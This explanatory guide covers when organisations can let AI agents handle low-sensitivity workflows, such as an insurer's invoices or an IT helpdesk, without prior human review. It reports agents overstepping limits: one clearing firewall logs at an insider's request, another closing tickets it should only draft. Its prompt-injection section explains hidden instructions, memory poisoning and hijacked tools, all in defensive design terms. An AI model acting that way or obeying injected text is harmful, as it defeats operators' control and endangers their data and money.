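# Letting AI run low-sensitivity workflows without human review: when it is safe to delegate

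## What unreviewed operation is and why it is considered

Unreviewed operation is the practice of letting an AI agent complete the cases in a workflow without prior review. A workflow is the sequence of steps that takes a case from arrival to completion, such as receiving, checking and paying an invoice. In prior review, a person checks each case and can stop it before the agent's action takes effect. Without it, people still set limits on what the agent may do and check a random sample of completed cases (an audit sample), and they can shut the system down.

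Some businesses already let AI agents change their software without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported an August survey by the technology news outlet VentureBeat. Of 140 respondents, 27% said their organisations let some low-risk agents deploy changes to live systems without human validation. Another 20% were working towards this within a year, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future.

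Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, though, the share that allowed or planned to allow such changes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group each month, so such a large drop in four weeks is probably due in part to who happened to answer. Still, Plumb notes that the drop was just as visible among final purchasing decision-makers alone (88% to 61%). Organisations also had a decent reason to be cautious, since 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release reported that, within the past year, at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure in front of customers.

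### Agents, action space and autonomy

There is no settled definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to deploy agents. The common core of the definitions is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose and carry out actions through tools over several steps. A tool is anything that lets the model inspect or change another system, such as a database query, an email account or a payment interface. A chatbot that misreads an invoice gives someone a wrong answer, but an agent with a payment tool can also pay the supplier the wrong amount.

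An agent's action space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do, whether or not the task needs it. Access beyond what the task needs causes the trouble. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, illustrates this with an organisation that gives an agent broad write access to the file system so it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

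An agent's autonomy is separate from the range of actions it can take. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and argues that it is a design decision. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching, while an agent with dozens of tools has little if it asks permission before using any of them.

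An organisation can set an agent's action space and its autonomy independently, and the model's general ability determines neither. A strong benchmark score does not by itself justify dropping prior review, and a fairly modest agent may do well enough alone on a simple, well-scoped job. For routine work, the attractive combination is a small action space with high autonomy.

### Grades of human involvement

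IMDA adapts the scheme of Feng, McDonald and Zhang into four grades, which run from the most human involvement to the least.

| Grade | What a person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves critical steps or handles failures only, for example a payment above a set amount |
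| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions afterwards |

The "may" in the last row covers both a company that has somebody properly check a sample of finished cases every week and one that stores logs nobody opens. Both have dropped prior review, but only the first has a way to find out that its agent is getting things wrong. It makes sense to split the row in two, making "does nothing" a separate grade below "audits afterwards".

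At the highest level defined by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the user only observes, with activity logs and an emergency off-switch. They write that the risks of this level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, since small errors can compound over many steps with nobody there to correct them. However, their observer-level agent is more extreme than most businesses would want, because it never hands a problem back and, when stuck, keeps trying until it finds a way round. A sensible invoice or helpdesk agent has escalation, meaning that the agent or a fixed rule passes a doubtful case to a person instead of completing it. Escalated cases get prior review and the rest do not, so a single agent can operate at two grades at once.

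IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, runs its internal IT helpdesk this way. Dayos sorted ticket types by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries, now go through without an engineer. The agent proposes a fix, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms or disputes it. Every two weeks a designated reviewer audits a cross-section using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence score. For another 30% of tickets, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off before anything happens. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments.

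Dayos removed prior review from most of its tickets but kept a fair amount of oversight. Its claim that it can correct any error in the first group without lasting damage is slightly overstated. Dayos can easily revoke access granted to the wrong person, but it can't undo what that person has already read, and with fortnightly audits they could have access for two weeks. The case study also gives no error rate.

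Usage data suggest that individuals are also moving toward less review. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied its programming agent, Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run without manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, where a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

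That is plausible, although experienced users may take on harder jobs that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The comparison is also limited because a programmer is usually at the keyboard while the agent works, whereas no one is watching an agent that pays invoices overnight. An automatic stop has to interrupt that agent, or an audit has to catch its mistakes after the money has been sent.

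### Two official positions

The strictest well-known advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It is the main recommendation of joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), was last modified on 10 September and still gives this advice.

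In version 1.5 of its framework, published on 20 May 2026, Singapore's IMDA writes that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". Agents act faster than people can follow. IMDA also warns that constant approval can cause alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Feng, McDonald and Zhang raise the same worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users whose only job is to approve an agent's actions.

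Anthropic saw signs of the volume problem in how customers use its models. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The company argues against requiring people to approve every action because it says this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The figures are also uncertain because Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

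The two official positions are compatible because the six agencies address which tasks an organisation should give to an agent, while IMDA addresses how closely people can watch agents once they are running. An organisation can follow both by giving agents only low-risk, non-sensitive work and not trying to watch every step.

The detailed advice overlaps too. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell operators to require human approval before high-impact actions, and they list auditing and reversibility among the controls to use after a task. IMDA also recommends approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, along with monitoring and regular audits.

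The six agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and to apply safeguards to match, so the more natural reading of their guidance is that an organisation picks controls to suit the action. A literal reading would be stricter, because their examples of human control points include mandatory approval for "decision-making steps", which would cover nearly everything an agent does, low-risk or not.

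Singapore is more relaxed about sensitive work. One of IMDA's case studies is a payroll agent, which its owner made acceptable by keeping salaries and bank details in secure hardware that the agent cannot reach. The six agencies would presumably object, since payroll is hard to call non-sensitive. This disagreement does not affect low-sensitivity workflows, but the meaning of "low-risk" does, and the six agencies give no numerical threshold for it.

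### An invented example: the insurer's invoices

In this invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, each for €500 or less and averaging €180. Larger invoices go through a different process. An agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and pays it. A human reviewer would cost €1.50 per invoice.

The agent therefore pays out about €1.8 million a month. Reviewing every invoice before payment would cost €15,000 a month, or €180,000 a year, a little over 0.8% of the money paid out. Whether saving that money justifies skipping the review depends on what the reviewer would have caught.

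Official guidance gives an insurer mixed support for this. IMDA's framework lists making payments, along with permanently deleting data, as examples of irreversible actions that should wait for human approval. But under its third grade of involvement, a payment needs approval only when it exceeds a predefined amount. Together, these seem to allow small payments without prior review, and the €500 cap could serve as the predefined amount. The framework doesn't show that €500 is the right number, and a cap on each invoice doesn't limit how much the agent can lose by making the same mistake on a thousand of them.

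ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. An audit that compares each payment with the order and the supplier's known bank account would be more likely to catch this fraud than one that only reads the logs.

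The risk therefore depends largely on what the agent can do. It is reasonable to call the work low-risk if the insurer's agent can pay only existing suppliers, against an open order, up to €500. That is hard to justify if the agent can also change a supplier's bank details, even though the invoices are identical.

The insurer may not need an agent. The six agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, and IMDA notes that deterministic workflows, which follow fixed rules, suit some jobs better. If every supplier sent invoices in one electronic format, an ordinary matching program would probably be enough. An agent becomes useful when invoices arrive as scans and PDFs in fifty different layouts.

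### The order of decisions

The insurer must settle seven questions before it drops prior review. Data, task and law come first because they depend more on the workflow than on the agent, are easy to examine, and can rule out unreviewed operation however good the model is. The agent's reliability comes before the value of review because a reviewer is only worth paying if there are errors to catch.

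1. Data: how much harm would follow if someone disclosed or altered the data, or made them unavailable? This is the data's sensitivity.
2. Task: what would a wrong payment do, and can the insurer undo it at a bearable cost before it causes harm (reversibility)? Can someone test the result against a rule, a record or a later event without repeating the work (checkability)?
3. Law: does any rule require a person to make or review the decision?
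4. Agent reliability: what is the agent's error rate, the share of completed cases that are wrong by a standard the insurer fixed beforehand?
5. Value of review: how many of those errors would a reviewer notice, and are they worth €1.50 an invoice?
6. Test evidence: how many test cases does the insurer need before it can trust the measured error rate?
7. Limits and audits: which permissions, caps, escalation rules and audit samples stay in place after release? A poor answer here sends the insurer back to the second question, because an agent with wider permissions is doing a riskier task.

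## Judging the sensitivity of the data

To judge how sensitive a workflow's data are, an organisation lists everything its agent can reach, rates each kind of data, and looks for ratings that are too low. It then checks whether the agent's access would let an outsider misuse the agent.

### What the agent can reach

The list should cover everything the agent can open, not only what the task uses. An agent that collects invoices from a shared mailbox can also read the rest of the mailbox, so rating only the invoices would miss the other messages. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that has access to everyone's meetings instead of just those of the person asking. Even if the bot is only used to book rooms, the calendar may reveal who is about to lose their job.

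An agent's login is a better guide to which data it can access than its instructions are. If an organisation tells an agent to ignore the personnel folder, that folder still belongs on the list of data to assess, because the agent can open it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there.

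Some of the data an agent holds are easy to forget. ASD's ACSC and its partners mention users' prompts, the organisation's own documents and the secret keys that open connected tools, and warn that keeping all of these in one place attracts attackers. The list should also record where the data go. IMDA notes that an agent can leak data to any outside service it sends them to, and that organisations may struggle to find out how an external provider stores data or what its agent infers from conversations. If the insurer rents its model from a vendor, the text of every invoice probably passes through the vendor's servers.

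### Rating the data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* in 2004. The standard, usually called FIPS 199, gives federal agencies a common scale for rating data. It is old but short and clear, and private companies can use it too.

An agency rates each type of information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A loss of confidentiality means unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity means unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability means that people can't access or use the information. Each rating depends on how bad the effect of that loss would be.

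| Rating | Adverse effect | The organisation's main functions | Money and assets | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Continue, but noticeably less effectively | Minor loss or damage | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Continue, but significantly less effectively | Significant loss or damage | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more stop | Major loss or damage | Death or life-threatening injury |

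A "limited adverse effect" is therefore one that leaves the organisation working and causes only minor harm or loss to it or anyone else. NIST doesn't put a figure on "minor" because each organisation has to apply the definitions in its own context. A loss of €25,000 would be minor for a large insurer but could close a small charity. It makes sense to write the figures down before rating anything, because people who want to automate a workflow will otherwise be tempted to rate every possible loss as minor. The insurer might, for example, count a loss of up to €25,000 from one incident as minor and a loss above €1 million as major.

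Harm to people is harder to quantify. NIST counts it as an adverse effect when someone loses privacy they are legally entitled to, even if they lose no money.

A system that holds several kinds of information takes the highest rating among them for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST gives the example of a purchasing system that holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The system as a whole is rated moderate, moderate and low. An organisation that wants a single label can use the highest of the three, but the label won't show which kind of risk it reflects. If the risk is to confidentiality, the data need to be kept away from the agent, but if it is to integrity, the agent can often safely read the data as long as it can't change them.

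A sensitivity rating should treat everything the agent can access as one system. An agent that handles low-rated requests but has a login to a moderate-rated customer database gets a moderate rating, even if it has never opened the database.

### How low ratings go wrong

Harmless records can become sensitive when combined. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft, defines personally identifiable information as information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, alone or when combined with other information linked to that person. A repair invoice with a claim number and a date doesn't identify anyone by itself, but an agent that can also open the claims system can use the number to find a name, an address and perhaps the fact that the house is empty after a fire.

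FIPS 199's rule for whole systems misses this because it takes the highest of the separate ratings, so any number of low ratings still comes out as low. Volume creates the same problem. One invoice reveals one price, but a year's worth (120,000 in the insurer's case) reveals nearly everything the insurer has negotiated with its smaller suppliers. The best fix is to list the combined data as a separate entry and rate that. This is consistent with the standard, which describes a power plant whose managers raise a confidentiality rating from low to moderate because the rule's result seems unrealistically low.

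Ordinary records can also reveal someone's health or beliefs by inference. Anyone who reads a taxi firm's invoice for three return trips a week to a dialysis centre can work out that the passenger probably has kidney failure. A catering order may reveal a guest's religion, and a bill for widening the doors in a home suggests that someone there has a disability. These are all financial records, so somebody who judges data by type will rate their sensitivity as low.

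A clerk could draw the same conclusions but rarely has a reason to. A language model draws them easily and may put one in a summary or a payment note, which turns a hint into a written statement about someone's health. IMDA also warns that an agent can disclose sensitive data simply because it fails to recognise them as sensitive, and inferred facts seem especially prone to this. The rating should therefore reflect what a curious reader could work out from a record, as well as what is written there. (Data protection law has its own categories of sensitive data, which matter for the legal question.)

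Memory causes a different problem by carrying data from one case into the next. An agent that starts each invoice afresh can leak only that invoice and whatever else it can open at the time. Some agents keep notes between cases, and IMDA lists such persistent memory as increasing the risk of access to sensitive data.

A few sensitive records can quickly raise the rating of an agent's memory. Suppose 2% of the insurer's invoices contain health information, scattered at random, and the agent keeps notes on every invoice. After 100 invoices, the chance that its memory includes health information is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 10,000 invoices a month, the agent would process that many on its first morning. Since the highest rating applies to the whole memory, the insurer would have to treat it as health data almost from the start.

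Memory also affects integrity. IMDA names memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent remembers, as a common threat. A false note about one supplier could distort every later payment to that supplier. IMDA adds that sensitive data are more likely to end up in logs or with a less secure agent when several agents share a memory.

For routine work, the simplest approach is to wipe the agent's memory after every case. If the agent needs to know that a certain supplier always puts the order number in the footer, a person can add that as a fixed rule. Auditors need the logs, so the insurer should store them where the agent can't read them and give them the same sensitivity rating as the most sensitive case they contain.

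### Public data can need high integrity

Public data carry no confidentiality risk, but they can still be sensitive because people who rely on them can come to harm if the data are wrong. In NIST's first worked example, an organisation publishes information on its web server. Confidentiality doesn't apply, but the organisation rates both integrity and availability as moderate.

Voting rules, for example, are public, but *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), notes that they differ from state to state and often from county to county, and can change between elections. Earlier ISD research found that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting topics with little authoritative information.

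*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported how seven chatbots and AI search tools handled questions about that year's US midterm elections. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

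A council that wanted an agent to answer voters' questions would be wrong to call the work low-sensitivity just because everything the agent reads is already on the council's website. A wrong answer may disclose nothing private, but someone who turns up a day late because of it has lost their vote.

FIPS 199, NIST's 2004 standard, defines a loss of integrity as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. A wrong answer doesn't meet that definition, and the official voting rules were intact throughout. The standard deals with breaches of security, but an agent can do the same damage by misreading a correct record. For agents, it's better to ask what would happen if someone acted on a wrong version of the data, whatever the cause of the error.

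Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The voting rules were equally sensitive in each case, since a wrong date does a voter the same harm whichever chatbot supplies it. An organisation should therefore rate the sensitivity of its data separately from the reliability of its agent. Otherwise it may rate the data too low because the agent seems reliable, and then count that reliability again when it considers the error rate.

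The study was interim, and its figures may not apply to an agent that answers only from a county's own up-to-date page.

### Prompt injection and the three-part rule

A FIPS 199 rating describes how bad a loss would be, not how likely it is. NIST tells agencies to combine the ratings with information about threats and vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is the vulnerability that most sets agents apart from ordinary software. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if they came from its operator. This can happen because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as one body of text and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

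Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal data. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have created and the agent might read. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, identified this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

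The untrusted content lets an attacker instruct the agent, the private data give the attacker something to steal, and the outward channel delivers it. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the agent is completely fooled. The test is therefore useful to an organisation that can't judge how easily its model is fooled, because the answer depends on the agent's connections. The outward channel is the hardest to spot because it can be anything the agent writes that an outsider can later read.

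Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned a similar idea into a design rule. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost, gives its terms. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes the state of something or communicates externally

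According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule effectively forbids running such an agent without review.

Willison's third property covers stolen data, while Meta's also covers changes the agent makes, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Meta's version is better for workflows that move money, because an attacker who gets an agent to pay a false invoice doesn't need to steal any data.

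Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that reads untrusted content and publishes to a public website may have no private data, but someone could still use it to publish a false voting date. The rule reduces the worst consequences of prompt injection, and Meta claims no more than that in the text. An agent that satisfies the rule still needs a check on what harm its mistakes could do.

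A workflow can also easily satisfy the rule without being safe, because the rule applies to a single session. An agent with persistent memory could read something malicious in one session and act on it in the next, with only two properties in each. A chain of agents can have the same problem if one reads outside documents and passes its notes to another that has private data and can communicate externally. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping the whole workflow to see where untrusted data can travel. The insurer should apply the rule to everything along that path.

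Meta presented the rule as necessary until research allows agents to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners gives little sign that this has happened. They write that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also say that existing security evaluations can be sensitive to small wording changes and only partly reflect real conditions, and that the resulting gaps make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A vendor's figure for how often its agent resists attack therefore deserves some scepticism, even if the vendor measured it honestly.

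Developers are acting with more confidence. Willison's page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans. In this mode, its programming agent asks for approval less often. Willison took the change as a sign that the company was really confident in the feature. Anthropic may well have good reasons for that confidence, but making the feature a default doesn't measure how well it resists attacks, and Willison's page still describes the three-part combination as a "nasty security hole".

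Even a good measured result would be less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying. If an agent resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A 1% failure rate is therefore more serious against a persistent attacker than in ordinary invoice processing, where it means that 1% of invoices are wrong. For unreviewed operation, it is safer to assume that an injection will eventually work, so the organisation should restrict what one could achieve.

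### Splitting the insurer's invoices

Suppose the insurer's first design gives its agent a login to the shared accounts mailbox, the list of open orders and the supplier file, along with the power to pay invoices and email suppliers. The same supplier file also serves the separate process for invoices above €500, which pays out €12 million a month. The insurer might rate the data like this:

| Data within reach | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
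|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | Low | Low | Low |
| Clinic invoices that name a patient | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Open orders | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Supplier file, including bank details | Low | High | Low |
| Everything else in the mailbox | Moderate | Low | Low |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Low** |

Most invoices are for stationery, cleaning, minor repairs and the like, and altering one would cost the insurer at most €500. All the data is rated low for availability because a few days' delay would only annoy suppliers. A clinic's invoice that names a patient is health data, and it is rated moderate for confidentiality because disclosing it could significantly harm the patient. Orders are rated moderate for integrity because someone who could alter them could get many false invoices paid, and more than 50 at €500 each would exceed the €25,000 that the insurer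 counts as a minor loss.

Bank details aren't very secret, since suppliers print them on their invoices, but changing an account number diverts every later payment meant for that supplier. The €500 cap doesn't prevent this because larger invoices use the same file. If someone changed the numbers for every supplier, the insurer could lose more than €1 million within two working days.

This design fails, even though nearly all the invoices are harmless. The insurer can fix most of the problem by reducing what the agent can reach. Giving invoices their own mailbox removes the last kind of data from the list. The agent gets read-only access to orders and no access to the supplier file. When it approves an invoice, it passes a supplier number to an ordinary payment program, which looks up the bank account. The payroll agent in IMDA's framework never touches bank details either. If the account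 printed on an invoice differs from the one on file, the payment program stops and a person investigates.

The remaining invoices have sensitive contents. Prior review would help only partly, because by the time a reviewer can stop a wrong payment, the agent has already read the patient's name. These invoices need to be diverted before the agent opens them, so the agent can't do the sorting. The insurer can give clinics a separate address and use a fixed rule to divert anything a known health provider sends to the main address. Invoices from unknown senders go to a person.

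Suppose 200 invoices a month come from health providers and another 800 come from suppliers whose invoices sometimes reveal personal circumstances, such as taxi firms, solicitors and builders who adapt homes for disabled people. If clerks process these 1,000 by hand at €6 each, the insurer spends €6,000 a month. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices would cost €15,000, so the insurer saves €9,000 and still keeps the agent away from nearly all the sensitive ones.

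The insurer may be able to make the invoices less sensitive by asking clinics to quote an order number instead of the patient's name and treatment. The insurer could still link that number to a patient through its claims system, so the invoice would remain personal data, but an agent without access to that system couldn't make the link.

The other 9,000 invoices must also pass Meta's rule, and they currently fail because the agent reads documents that anyone could have sent, can use the payment system, and moves money. The insurer can deal with this by dividing the work between two components. The first reads the invoice but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with a supplier number, order number, date and amount. The second, a conventional program, checks the form against the open order and makes the payment without receiving the invoice's text. Neither component can send email, so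 a clerk handles queries to suppliers.

A hidden instruction could still make the reading component fill in the form wrongly, but the worst result would be a payment of up to €500 to an existing supplier, at the account on file, against an open order. A dishonest supplier could attempt much the same with an ordinary inflated invoice.

A few sensitive details will still reach the agent, such as a guest's allergy on a caterer's bill. If one invoice in 500 contains such a detail, the agent will read 18 of them among the 9,000 invoices it handles each month. The form has no field for an allergy and the insurer wipes the agent's memory after each case, so the detail reaches only the model's vendor and the logs. It is therefore reasonable to rate the invoices as low-sensitivity, provided the vendor's contract forbids it to keep the text.

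## Judging the task: harm, reversal, checking and scale

An organisation has to score the task as well as the data, because a task that uses only low-sensitivity data can still be unsafe to leave unreviewed. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms and one that cancels bookings may read the same harmless calendar, but the cancelling agent can leave forty people without a room.

### The criteria and how to score them

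IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how severe the harm is) and likelihood (how probable it is). The impact factors are how much error the work tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data, its access to external systems, the range of its actions, and whether those actions can be reversed. The likelihood factors are the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, access to external systems, reliance on an outside provider, and the complexity of the whole system, such as when several agents hand work to each other. Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent can do more damage by acting on them and is more likely to encounter an attacker's instructions when reading from them.

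It helps to assess impact and likelihood separately, because reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the other. A simpler procedure makes errors rarer, while a spending cap limits the harm from each one. Multiplying the two also hides how large a single loss could be. An error that costs €10 once in 100 cases and one that costs €100,000 once in a million both average 10 cents a case. Most organisations could absorb the €10 errors indefinitely, but one €100,000 error might put a small organisation out of business.

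IMDA's table has no entry for checkability, meaning whether anyone could tell that the agent's work was wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a theoretical proposal from Google DeepMind for how people and agents should hand over tasks, includes it as "verifiability". A mathematical proof is easy to check, unlike open-ended research. The paper also lists subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference. An auditor can't calculate an error rate for logo designs, because two people can disagree about a logo without either being wrong.

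In the workshop white paper *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) use only verifiability, reversibility and stakes to decide how much to delegate to an agent. They count an action as reversible only if someone can correct it before serious harm occurs.

Together, these sources suggest seven criteria for the task itself.

| Criterion | Favours unreviewed operation | Favours prior review |
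|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | Small loss, which the organisation bears | Someone could lose income, health or legal rights |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo it cheaply before it does harm | Harm starts at once, or other people act on the error |
| Checkability | A rule, record or later event shows whether the result is right | Checking means repeating the work, or is a matter of taste |
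| Range of actions | A few fixed tools, mostly read-only | Control of a whole computer, or write access to many systems |
| Complexity | A few steps in a written procedure | Many steps, or a policy that needs interpretation |
| Exposure to outside systems | Reads records that trusted staff maintain | Reads the web or incoming mail, or acts on other organisations' systems |
| Number of cases | Staff would notice a fault after a handful | Thousands of cases could go through first |

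IMDA doesn't weight its factors. A simple method is to score each criterion 0 (favourable), 1 (doubtful) or 2 (unfavourable), without averaging the scores. A task that scores 2 for severity and 0 for everything else averages less than 0.3, which looks excellent even if an error could put someone in hospital.

Some criteria should rule out unreviewed operation on their own. A score of 2 for severity should be enough, and so should a 2 for checkability, because an organisation that can't recognise errors can't measure an error rate or run a useful audit. A 2 for reversibility should also rule it out unless severity is 0, since nobody needs to undo a harmless mistake. Range, complexity and exposure are easier to improve by redesigning the workflow. To account for the number of cases, it is best to score severity twice, once for a single error and once for all the cases the agent could get wrong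 before someone stopped it.

Some parts of a task may be easy to check even when the whole is not. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until someone can verify the output of each part, and delegating only then. In complaint handling, for instance, it's easy to check whether an agent found the right order number, but much harder to check whether €50 was a fair goodwill payment. The agent can find the order and leave the decision about the amount to a person.

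When a task is split into parts, every part can pass its check while the whole is wrong. An agent might read an invoice correctly, match it to the right order and pay the right amount for goods that never arrived. The organisation therefore needs to check the final result too, for example against a delivery record.

The tasks that score best also tend to be the ones junior staff learn the job on. Wu and colleagues warn that delegating them may leave an organisation without people who can recognise an agent's mistakes. This is a good reason to keep giving people some of the easy cases, even when the agent handles them well.

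### How Dayos sorted its helpdesk tickets

Before launch, Dayos, the Singapore company with the largely automated IT helpdesk, rated every type of ticket on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. IMDA's case study lists the ratings.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Dayos's rating | Examples | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The requester confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks |
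| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Changes to the ledger's list of accounts, failed connections between systems | An engineer approves each fix |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | People do the work |

Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It may let the agent handle some third-tier actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective.

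Sorting by ticket type is sensible because the company can settle the tiers once, in advance, instead of leaving the agent to decide how much freedom it should have in each case. But the agent also classifies the incoming tickets, so it could put one in the wrong tier. If it confuses "access requests" with "permission modifications", which sound similar, a change that Dayos considers too dangerous for the agent could go through without an engineer.

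Dayos's questions also leave out checkability, which varies among the tasks in its first tier. Someone who asks for a new password knows within seconds whether it works. But a user who requests access to one folder and gets access to ten has little reason to complain, so their confirmation is almost no evidence that the agent was right.

Dayos supplied this account and sells the platform the agent runs on. Without error rates or audit results, an outsider can't tell whether 60% was the right share to automate.

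### What Canada's rule would take to satisfy

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal departments, has a stricter test. When an agent's action changes the state of a system, the design should include a review or confirmation step unless the expected impact is "demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible". Sending, publishing, approving, spending and updating records all count as changes of state.

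The guide doesn't specify what would show that the impact is low. The best evidence is probably a record of the harm the same mistakes caused when people did the work, together with a limit that the agent can't override. A manager's belief that nothing much could go wrong shouldn't count as evidence. The organisation should also consider the worst credible case, because "expected impact" is an average and can be low even if one case in 50,000 is a disaster.

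To demonstrate that an action is trivially reversible, an organisation can rehearse the reversal. Someone who didn't build the agent tries to undo a few hundred of its actions on a test copy, and a colleague times them. The Government of Canada suggests similar measurements, including the time to pause the agent and the time to fix the result. The action passes if

time to notice + time to stop + time to fix < time until harm begins.

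The time it takes to notice an error is often the longest part of reversing it, and the easiest to forget. An error that takes two seconds to undo can still cause harm for six weeks if nobody notices it until then.

The guide's glossary sets a looser standard for reversibility than its rule does. It counts previews and approvals as ways to make an action reversible, and accepts "clear steps for corrective action" when a full undo isn't possible. Almost any action would meet that definition, since even a written apology could count as corrective action. The rule works better if "trivially reversible" means that staff can restore the earlier state.

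A sent email fails this test. IMDA and Tomašev and colleagues both give external emails as an example of an action that is hard or impossible to reverse, and a correction can't undo what the recipient has already read or done. Canada's rule requires both low impact and easy reversal, so an agent would need approval even to send "We have received your invoice". That seems excessive, and it would be reasonable to exempt messages with fixed wording sent to an address already on file. An organisation can hold other messages for an hour before sending them, but this helps only if a person or system checks them in that time.

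A closed ticket looks much easier to reverse because staff can reopen it, but they first have to know it was closed by mistake. In the guide's case study, a service agent that should only draft replies starts closing tickets when demand surges, because certain replies automatically mark a ticket as resolved. Some clients get incomplete service. In the well-managed version, the agent still triggers closures, but an alert goes off, the log shows which tickets it closed, and staff reopen them with a step they have already tested. Without the alert, staff might have waited for complaints from people who assumed someone was dealing with their problem. A ticket about a slow laptop therefore passes the reversal test, but one about a benefit application due on Friday may not, because staff might reopen it too late.

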